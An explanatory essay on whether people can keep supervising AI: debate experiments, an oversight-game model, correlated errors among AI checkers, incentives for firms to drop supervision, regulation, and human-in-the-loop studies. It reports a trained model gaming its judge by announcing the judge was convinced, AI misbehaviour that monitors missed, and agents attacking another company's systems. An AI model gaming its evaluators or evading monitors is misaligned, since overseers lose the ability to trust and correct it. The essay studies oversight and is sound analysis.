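Debate has done better in some later experiments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 507 people about ten scientific and technological topics unfamiliar to most of the public. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It started below 50% partly because the experiment deliberately included many people who held a false belief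 about the topic. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI argued for one of the statements.

With debate, people were right about 58% of the time, and accuracy reached 65.3% when groups of judges cast weighted votes. Results for AI judges were mixed: GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could plausibly be due to chance. These mixed results are a problem for a plan that relies on AI systems to do most of the checking.

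*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such mixed results. In each of five pairs of models, a weaker model judged a stronger one's answers to programming and logic problems with known answers. Adding a critic from the stronger model helped in three pairs, where judges approved wrong answers less often by 7 to 10 percentage points, and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and when the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, so this kind of oversight could need fairly little computation.

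Longer debates may still be useful in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a weakened judge stayed more reliable when the first debater could answer the critic. Without a critic, the model being trained learned tricks such as announcing that the judge was convinced.

Some earlier successes may not last. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed data from a more optimistic study and found that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

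### The Oversight Game

If an AI could tell which decisions needed a person's attention, people could ignore the rest. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this arrangement. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act alone or ask for oversight, while the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust the AI or oversee it. The person can change the action or shut the AI down only if the AI asks and the person chooses to oversee. The person can't stop an AI that acts alone, because the model represents operations where forced intervention would be impractical or impossible.

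Their main theorem gives conditions under which more autonomy can't harm the person. If the AI benefits from switching from asking to acting alone in some situation, the person is at least as well off as before. The first condition is that the game is a *Markov potential game*, which means that the long-run values to the AI and the person have the form

*V*(AI) = Φ(AI's policy, person's policy) + *U*(person's policy)

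*V*(person) = Φ(AI's policy, person's policy) + *W*(AI's policy).

The shared part, Φ, depends on what both the AI and the person do, but neither can change their own remaining term, *U* or *W*. The second condition is that *W* doesn't fall when the AI switches from asking to acting alone. This rules out a person who benefits from being asked, such as a reviewer paid per question.

When the AI switches, *U* stays the same, so any gain to the AI must come from a rise in Φ. The person gets the same rise in Φ, and *W* doesn't fall, so the person can't lose.

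A designer can meet both conditions by giving the AI and the person the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. The theorem is then almost trivial, because whatever is good for one is equally good for the other. If each reward can differ from the shared one by up to κ per step, the person's loss can be as large as 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is how much the next step counts relative to the present one. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, the limit is 40, so a small difference between the rewards can allow a large loss.

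In one experiment, an AI had to cross a grid containing lava, which it had not encountered in training. A simulated person could recognise danger but didn't know the way, and could only choose at random among safe moves. The pair learned to avoid the lava completely, with the person intervening on about 28% of steps. In a second experiment, two language models, one playing the AI and the other the person, learned to handle tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the AI consulted the person at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones. Because a language model played the person, the experiment is not evidence that real people would be as attentive.

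Competition can make oversight less worthwhile by raising the penalty for consultation in the shared reward. In the lava experiment, an unsafe action loses 50 points, and asking and overseeing lose 0.1 each. If oversight always prevents the unsafe action, it is worthwhile whenever the risk of that action exceeds 0.4%. If faster rivals raise the combined penalty for asking and overseeing to 10 points, the risk must exceed 20%. The theorem still holds, because the penalty also reduces the reward of the "person" in it. But it doesn't protect outsiders whose losses the designer leaves out of the reward.

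### Shared blind spots

AI supervision works much less well if the checkers make the same mistakes as the systems they check. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of bad decisions. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1%. If the correlation between their mistakes is *r*, both miss

0.1² + *r* × 0.1 × 0.9.

With a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 5.5%, so the second checker catches less than half of what the first one misses, instead of nine-tenths. With a correlation of 1, it catches none of it.

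*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. Differences in question difficulty explained little of this, and a preliminary analysis suggested that changing the models' architecture may not be enough to make their mistakes more varied. Catalini and colleagues' advice to use models from different families may therefore help less than hoped.

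*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when people train AI systems by correcting the errors they notice, the remaining errors will tend to be the kind that people miss. This is especially worrying in alignment research, where a mistake could lead developers to believe that a system is safe to leave unsupervised when it isn't. OpenAI's reports of October and November 2026 describe misbehaviour that its monitors missed.

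## The dispute over whether people can agree to hold back

Christiano did not think that autonomous operations were bound to win. In his document on Arbital, he makes an exception for "explicit coordination (and a willingness to make short-term sacrifices)", but he does not explain how competitors would coordinate or what would stop them from cheating.

### Two firms

A simple game shows the difficulty of agreeing to hold back. Two firms each decide whether to supervise their AI systems, and each firm's yearly profit, in millions of dollars, depends on both decisions.

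| | Firm B supervises | Firm B drops supervision |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A supervises** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| **Firm A drops supervision** | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

If Firm B keeps supervision, Firm A earns 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If Firm B drops supervision, Firm A earns 2 by dropping it too and 1 by keeping it. Firm A therefore earns 1 more by dropping supervision whatever Firm B does, and the same is true for Firm B. Both drop it and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

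A promise doesn't change these numbers, but a penalty does. A firm will keep supervision, again whatever its rival does, if the expected penalty for dropping it is more than 1. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A fine of 5 is enough if the authorities catch more than one offender in five, and a fine of 2 only if they catch more than half. The gain from cheating may grow, however. In the earlier speed-limit example, the autonomous operation's advantage rose from 1.45 times to 51 times as machines became faster, so a fine that deters firms this year could be far too small a few years later.

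If the firms expect to compete indefinitely, they might not need a regulator. Each could supervise for as long as the other does, and threaten to drop supervision for good after the other's first lapse. Let *d* be how much the next round counts relative to this one. A firm that keeps to the arrangement earns 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. A firm that cheats earns 4 once and 2 in every later round, which is worth 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation can hold if

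3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*),

which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/2. The cheat gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so the next round has to count at least half as much as this one.

This works less well if cheating is hard to see. If a firm can hide it for *m* rounds, the condition becomes *d*ᵐ ≥ 1/2. With quarterly rounds and a year before anyone notices, *d* has to be at least 0.84. The threat is also useless against a firm that doesn't expect many more rounds, such as one close to bankruptcy or one that believes whoever first builds *superintelligence* (AI far more capable than any person) will win everything. If a firm ever carries out the threat, both firms end up unsupervised for good, which is bad for anyone who wanted supervision for reasons other than profit.

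### Firms that only need reassurance

The problem becomes much easier if a firm earns 2.5 instead of 4 when it alone drops supervision, perhaps because customers stop trusting it. Firm A then earns more by supervising if Firm B supervises (3 against 2.5), and more by dropping supervision if Firm B drops it (2 against 1). Neither firm wants to cheat on an agreement that the other is keeping. This is called an *assurance game* because each firm only needs to be confident that the other will keep the agreement.

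If Firm A thinks that Firm B will supervise with probability *p*, Firm A expects to earn 1 + 2*p* by supervising and 2 + 0.5*p* by not supervising. Supervising is therefore better only if *p* is above two-thirds. A firm that is only 60% sure its rival will supervise will drop supervision, even though it would prefer that both supervise.

Inspections can solve this problem without any fines. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work inside every leading AI company, with access like an employee's, and check whether it follows its safety practices. He regards this as the step that would make any commitment to slow down verifiable. OpenAI complained of the same lack of information in *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 statement, saying that it increasingly makes important safety decisions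 without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

It is hard to tell from such statements which game the companies are playing. A firm in the prisoner's dilemma would also like its rival to believe that it will hold back, because a firm that doesn't supervise earns 4 if its rival does and 2 if its rival doesn't. Actions that put a company at a disadvantage are better evidence. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". But OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July, so it also had reasons of its own to stop.

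### Ways to set the penalty

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, makes a detailed case for restraint. He wants governments to prevent companies from building AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. He would allow systems that lack one of these properties, subject to rules that depend on the risk. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but narrow, and a very capable system that only answers questions is not autonomous. He thinks such systems can provide almost everything people want from AI.

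His fastest measure is liability. Companies that create or operate AI with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it does, even if they weren't careless, as the owner of a wild animal does. Everyone responsible for the system would be jointly liable and would divide the bill among themselves. A developer could avoid this strict liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, or that it has good enough guarantees of safety and control. Strict liability would make autonomy more expensive, which is the kind of change needed in the two-firm game.

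Liability can work without anyone inspecting how a firm supervises its AI, but someone has to notice the harm, trace it to an AI system and win in court. A firm that expects to pay for only a small part of the damage will still lay off its human reviewers. Aguirre expects fault to be hard to trace, and lawsuits to take years and end in fines that mean little to large companies. He therefore wants executives to be personally liable as well, and judges to be able to halt dangerous work before it does harm.

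Licensing, his second measure, is meant to act earlier. Developers would need a licence to build or release a powerful system, and the most capable systems would need numerical guarantees of safety and control before development began. Inspectors would have to work out what a system can do before anyone uses it. If the licence required human supervision, they would also have to tell effective oversight from nominal oversight, and the two can produce identical records of approvals. (One way to find out would be to slip some bad decisions in among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch.)

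Limits on computing power are the easiest of Aguirre's measures to check. He proposed that governments initially cap the computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and a system's speed at 10²⁰ operations a second. As of March 2025, no developer had used as many as 10²⁷ operations to train a model. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of those chips, so regulators would have few companies to watch.

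Regulators could do much of the enforcement through the chips themselves. Each chip contains a secret key for signing messages, and a regulator could estimate a chip's location by timing its signed reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within a millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away. Manufacturers could also build chips that connect only to approved chips, or that stop working unless the regulator keeps renewing their licence.

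But counting operations measures a system's size, not whether anyone supervises it. A small system that runs a company with no human involvement would pass, and a huge one with excellent reviewers might not. The speed limit is more relevant to Christiano's argument because it reduces the temptation to cheat rather than punishing cheating. In the earlier example, the advantage gained by removing people would fall from 51 times to 1.45 times if machines were held to 10 times human speed instead of 1,000. An operator could still run many slow systems side by side, so regulators would also need to control the connections between them.

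Aguirre admits that the caps would become less useful over time. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that applied to the most capable systems, the cap would have to fall about a hundredfold in five years to hold their abilities steady. It would drop from 10²⁷ operations to 10²⁵, the level at which he wanted developers to start reporting their use. Chips also become cheaper, so regulators would have to watch more and smaller groups of them.

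His plan also requires at least the United States and China to each decide not to build superintelligence. A treaty would then assure each that the other was complying. He hopes that the two countries are in an assurance game, or will come to see that they are, but concedes that the record of stopping major powers from developing a technology they badly want "isn't great". The early signs were discouraging. According to the commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump answered Amodei's September call for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". A leader who believes that the winner takes everything has little reason to care about later rounds.

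### Who makes the sacrifice

In the two-firm game, each firm gives up the extra 1 it could have earned by cheating, and both are better off as a result. The game leaves out the effects on everyone else. Two firms that agree to keep their prices high can face the same payoffs: 3 each if both keep to the agreement, 4 for one that undercuts the other, and 2 each if they compete. Competition law exists to keep such firms earning 2, because their customers usually benefit.

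An agreement to hold back on AI can look like a cartel. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that American courts could treat one as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the political objection that large companies can afford evaluators and compliance staff but new ones may not be able to, so newcomers would bear much of the burden and Anthropic would benefit. This is a fair worry about licensing and inspections, but it is weaker against computing caps, which affect the largest developers first. Liability costs fall mainly on whoever runs the dangerous systems, although those companies would pass some of the cost on to their customers.

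Holding back would also harm people who are waiting for what AI might produce. Amodei, who favours slowing down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Aguirre thinks "we may lose surprisingly little", because some of the most capable scientific systems are narrow and need far less computation than his proposed caps allow. Sytsma's simulations for RAND imply a much larger loss, but they assume the autonomous agents are safe.

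### The case that restraint only delays automation

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, think the whole effort is misguided. They run Mechanize, a company that sells tools for automating work, and end their essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. They argue that companies will inevitably build agents that replace workers entirely, because such agents are far more useful than tools that assist people, and that anyone who declines to build them only leaves the work to someone else. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but "these actions will only delay the inevitable".

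Their first argument is that people discover technologies more than they choose them. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of making aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. When Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, tax officials and a standing army, although their civilisation and his had developed separately for over 10,000 years.

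Their argument about AI itself is close to Christiano's. If cleaning a room requires a person to be there, even one with a better vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm, the number of clean rooms depends on the number of people. A thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They conclude that companies that see this will do well while the others struggle, and that a country that rejects AI will quickly fall far behind.

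They also welcome full automation because it could bring cures that greatly extend the lives of billions of people, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. They would rather speed it up than preserve human jobs for a little longer.

Even if they are right that restraint can only delay automation, the delay may be worthwhile. Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to improve alignment. In the two-firm game, better alignment would reduce what a firm loses by keeping its AI safe. It would also matter a great deal whether full automation arrived before or after people could trust the machines.

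### Four technologies

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people have held back some technologies, but they expect AI to be different. They argue that restraint works only when a technology offers no quick and overwhelming advantage.

They accept that the United States nearly gave up nuclear power, but point out that it could burn coal, oil or gas instead at a similar cost. In terms of the game, the gain from cheating was small. This is a reasonable explanation, but it doesn't rule out restraint for AI. If supervised AI becomes nearly as good as autonomous AI, it will be a similar substitute, and people could give up autonomous AI without losing much.

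Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Barnett and colleagues treat this as the real test of whether people can control a technology. Restraint failed to prevent the invention of nuclear weapons, but it did much better at limiting how many countries have them and what those countries do with them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, and no country has used one in war since 1945.

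In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, prosecuted developers and promoted the Clipper Chip, which gave the government a way to read messages. Barnett and colleagues say these efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Anyone could copy it at almost no cost, and the authorities could hardly tell who had it. This case is a good guide to what will happen to AI models that anyone can already download, but a worse guide to models that nobody has trained yet, because training the largest ones takes huge numbers of scarce chips.

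Barnett and colleagues call human cloning an apparently genuine counterexample, but note that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. Both points are sensible, and they make cloning weak evidence for either side. The same goes for Aguirre's observation that armies have chosen not to develop cloned or genetically engineered soldiers.

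Together, the cases suggest that restraint is hardest when cheating brings a large and immediate gain and nobody can detect it. Autonomous AI could bring such a gain in war, finance and software. Large training runs are easier to detect than encryption was, but a firm that quietly stops reading what it approves is harder to detect.

Barnett and colleagues concede that when a technology offers an overwhelming advantage, "Delaying or regulating its use may be possible", even though giving it up entirely is not. This concession matters more than any of the examples, because a rule that people must understand and approve important decisions regulates how firms use AI without stopping anyone from developing autonomous agents. For their argument to apply to such a rule, they would have to show that countries that adopted it would fall too far behind to keep it, and the essay doesn't estimate how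 far behind they would fall.

### Drago's reply

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago accuses them of treating technology like Calvinist predestination, which leaves nobody to blame for what they build. Drago also has a commercial interest in the answer, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that works for an individual user.

His first example is the wheel, which the Aztecs put on children's toys but never used for transport, although people could have pulled carts or pushed wheelbarrows. The Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs instead of using carts. These cases are good evidence against the claim that every society finds the same efficient solutions. They are less reassuring about competition, because the Aztecs' neighbours had no carts either, whereas a firm that falls behind on speed will have to compete with faster rivals.

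Renewable energy is a better example. For a long time it couldn't compete with fossil fuels, but governments and investors funded it anyway, and as the industry grew, its costs fell until it could. Drago wants the same for AI that assists people. He thinks it already produces more value than AI that replaces them and has more potential customers, which would let its makers improve it faster. Workers threatened by automation would pay well for tools that keep them employed. He proposes personal AI systems, cheaper models that small groups can run themselves, and powerful systems for narrow scientific problems.

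This approach makes the supervised option more profitable, which changes the payoffs in the game without requiring any agreement. Drago acknowledges that timing is a problem, because the world had decades to develop solar panels after industrialisation, but people can pay for AI that assists them only while they still earn wages. He also can't promise that assistive AI will keep up with full automation.

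Drago calls the Mechanize thesis unfalsifiable because its defenders can say that a technology offered no decisive advantage whether people develop it early or leave it undeveloped. This is a serious problem for the claim that the future is already fixed, but less of one for the narrower claim about quick and overwhelming advantages. Researchers could test that claim by estimating a technology's advantage before seeing whether people develop it.

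He also asks why people who believe an outcome is inevitable need to recruit anyone to bring it about. Good AI researchers are so scarce that Meta reportedly offered one a billion dollars, which the researcher turned down, so talented people who refuse to work on full automation could slow it. Barnett and colleagues could answer that someone else will take the job, but that answer is weakest while few people can do the work.

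On whether full automation is desirable, Drago quotes Barnett's own forecast from earlier in 2025. Barnett gave a one-in-three chance that within 20 years wages would fall below what a person needs to survive, and a two-in-three chance that this would happen within 100 years. Mechanize expects people to live well anyway on investments, welfare and charity, and cites Qatar, where oil and gas wealth supports the citizens. Drago replies that most states that depend on natural resources have treated their people much worse.

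### The argument of November 2026

In November 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies publicly discussed a related question, whether humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios report based on unnamed sources, Mills (2026) wrote that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

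Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Amodei. In February, Amodei had said that people would "really want to turn it over" to AI where lives or safety are at stake. But he had also said that there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. In his full reply, which appears in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he called handing over governance "a terrible idea" and said the old argument against autocracy, that efficiency is no reason to give up self-determination, applies to AI "word for word". He described his view of automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, as "mixed". He thought it would often be desirable, but that people might want to limit how far AI builds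 its own successors and slow some uses that threaten jobs. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Axios stood by its story.

Amodei's rivals had already spoken up for human control. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future", and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* reports that Altman also called it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in return for all their control over the future. Amodei accused unnamed chief executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

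None of these executives publicly favours letting AI govern. They also seem to agree broadly that AI should do more and more tasks from start to finish, which is where Christiano's argument applies. Amodei's distinction between tasks and governance is clear enough for a self-driving car, but much less clear for a bank whose AI systems decide who gets a loan or a ministry whose AI systems draft all its rules. Deciding on one loan or drafting one rule is a task, but many of them together may amount to governing.

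In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that the companies have no real alternative to a handover, however much they dislike the idea. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not building superintelligence. OpenAI's statement of 30 November is partly in line with his view. It says the company would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future, and it proposes limits on how intelligent such systems become relative to people. These limits would depend on shared standards, so that careful companies don't fall behind.

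Many people in the industry doubt that anyone will hold back. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who expects AI to end up ruling humanity. He said he would prefer a different outcome, but that superintelligence was something "we cannot stop at this point". In an assurance game, the belief that no one will hold back can be self-fulfilling. If every company thinks the chance that its rivals will hold back is below two-thirds, they will all go ahead, including those that would have preferred to stop.

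Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this resignation the "silent consensus". Speaking for himself, he argued against it in a Harvard lecture, later published as Ball (2026), *The Silent Consensus*. "I detest the sense of inevitability," he said (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He argued that people who held this view five or ten years ago would have expected AI as capable as today's to put far more people out of work than it has. But he accepted that he could be wrong, and said that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window".

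## Whether a human in the loop improves the work

Supervised operations can compete on quality if human review improves the work, but if it only causes delay, they will need laws that protect them or customers who insist on a human. Christiano worried mainly about the delay. Gwern expected people to make the results worse as well, while Narayanan and Kapoor think unsupervised systems make too many mistakes to be good business.

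Researchers have tested many times whether a human in the loop improves the work, usually by comparing people who use AI with people who don't. The people with AI tend to do better, which is a reason to buy AI. But a supervised firm also has to compete with rivals that run the same AI without people, so its people working with AI need to do better than the AI would alone.

### When a reviewer helps

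Suppose an AI gets a share *a* of its answers right. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its mistakes, but also replaces a share *f* of its right answers with wrong ones. After review, the share of right answers is

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*,

so the reviewer helps only if

*c*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

If the AI is right 73% of the time, a reviewer who corrects half of its mistakes helps as long as they spoil fewer than about 18% of its right answers. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the same reviewer has to spoil fewer than one right answer in 198 to help, and at 99.9%, fewer than one in 1,998. So as the AI improves, a reviewer whose skill stays the same can go from improving the work to harming it.

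*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. The results are in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

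Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.46, but where the AI was better, adding a person worsened the results by 0.54. One set of experiments shows both effects, using the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. In identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's 73% on its own. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

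Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) had AI agents search for newer experiments on generative AI and extract the results from 420 papers. It found the same pattern, with people and AI together beating people alone by 0.53 but falling 0.35 short of the better of the two working alone. The shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and only 171 of the 1,955 measurements included the AI working alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

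### Doctors and consultants

Medicine has some of the best trials, because doctors' diagnoses can be graded against real cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases. Doctors with a language model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

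One explanation was that the doctors didn't know how to use the model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) therefore built a version of GPT-4 that made its own assessment, compared it with the doctor's and pointed out where they disagreed. In their trial of 70 doctors, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. With this design, the doctors closed most of the gap with the AI alone, which scored 87% (90% according to the paper's abstract), but they didn't outperform it. The remaining difference was not statistically significant.

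The gap was much wider in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026). Its 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, each assessed up to ten difficult cases, for 556 assessments in all. Their top three diagnoses included the right one 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% with it, compared with 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. In 178 assessments the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right, but the doctor switched to the right answer in only 85 of them. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors similarly corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses after seeing the AI's advice.

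Doctors in the kidney trial resisted bad advice as well as good. Mistaken suggestions turned only one of 69 right answers into a wrong one. Other studies are less reassuring. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 dermatology doctors whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with AI. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations of the AI's advice did not significantly reduce this loss.

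*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), a randomised trial at Yale, recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and gave most of them one of 13 language models. Their tasks, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a supplier contract, took about 26 minutes on average. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. On tasks that needed only analysis and writing, people without AI averaged 3.52 and those with AI averaged 4.34.

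Merali also had the models do these tasks alone. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model raised its grade by about half a point, and the best models scored above 6. But people who used the best models scored about 4.35, the same as people who used the weakest. People therefore improved the weak models' work, which scored between 3.3 and 3.7 alone, and made the strong models' work worse.

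| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| General diagnosis, 2024 trial | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
| General diagnosis, 2025 trial | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Kidney diagnosis | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Office analysis and writing (out of 7) | 3.5 | 4.3 | above 6 for the best models |

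Participants in Merali's trial did the task themselves with a chatbot's help rather than reviewing a finished answer. The trial therefore didn't test whether a human reviewer cancels out the benefit of better AI, though it is sometimes taken to show this. Some participants may have asked the chatbot the wrong questions. Still, they had a good reason to use its best work, because a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay from $15 to $30. Many people with a top model could probably have earned more by handing in its answer unchanged. Better models did make participants faster, and each year of progress cut the time per task by about 8%.

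However, people sometimes do benefit from better models. In an earlier trial with the same main title, Merali (2024) gave each of 300 professional translators one of 13 models. A tenfold increase in a model's computing power raised the translators' grades by 0.18 standard deviations. The benefits were four times larger for less skilled translators.

### Leaving people the uncertain cases

A firm doesn't have to involve a person in every case. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) works out which cases the firm should leave to people. Participants in the study judged whether factual statements were true, with help from a GPT-4o estimate.

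Suppose the AI gives a statement a probability *x* of being true. If the AI decides alone, it calls the statement true when *x* is above one half and false otherwise, so it is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). Let *V*(*x*) be the probability that a person who sees the AI's estimate gets the answer right. The firm should ask a person only if

*V*(*x*) > max(*x*, 1 − *x*).

In this experiment, that meant leaving people the statements that the AI gave a probability of about 33% to 69%, and letting the AI decide the rest.

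People were right 68.9% of the time on their own and 72.3% of the time when they saw the AI's estimate for every statement. The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time. Dividing the statements between people and the AI gave the best result, 74.9%, and showing people the AI's estimates for their share made little difference. People did worse than the AI on statements where it was confident, mainly because they relied too much on their own information. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1.

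This agrees with the 2026 results of Vaccaro and colleagues, in which human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. Their result was only a correlation, but the fact-checking experiment tested such a division directly.

The advantage shrinks as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if the same people worked with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with access to the internet. The AI alone scored 86.4%. They estimated that having people decide every statement would lower this to 83.0%, and that the best division of work would raise it to 86.7%. Under that division, people would handle 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would still do slightly better on them than the AI. But a firm might reasonably decide that a gain of about 0.3 percentage points was not worth the wages.

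The participants were amateurs, so a professional fact-checker might add more. The test also has mistakes. When the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, they found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 cases.

### Paying people to stay alert

Keeping reviewers alert costs more as AI improves, a problem Bastani and Cachon call the "human-AI contracting paradox". Yin, Su and Li (2026) generalise it in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

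In a simple version, checking an item takes $1 worth of the reviewer's effort and always reveals any mistake. The employer can't see whether the reviewer has checked, so it pays a reward *R* for each item that turns out to be right. If the AI is wrong with probability *p*, checking changes the outcome only that often, so it is worth *pR* to the reviewer. The reviewer will check only if *pR* is at least $1, so *R* must be at least 1/*p* dollars. That is $10 an item if the AI makes one mistake in ten, $100 if it makes one in a hundred, and $1,000 if it makes one in a thousand. The employer also has to pay this reward for nearly every item, because nearly every item is right.

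Random spot checks don't solve the problem, because the items the employer checks are also nearly always right. Yin and colleagues prove that the necessary pay grows without limit under any rule based only on accuracy, although it may grow more slowly than in this example.

According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, an employer in this position may sensibly delay adopting better AI, choose a less reliable system because it keeps reviewers attentive, or drop the reviewers and accept an occasional failure. Dropping the reviewers is probably the cheapest option in a competitive market.

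Yin and colleagues propose planting mistakes for reviewers to catch. If the employer puts a known mistake in 5% of the items and pays $20 for each one caught, it pays only about $1 per item on average, and the reviewer has a reason to check however reliable the AI is. This works as long as reviewers can't tell planted mistakes from real ones. Employers can reuse the AI's past mistakes, but these give reviewers little practice at spotting new kinds of mistakes.

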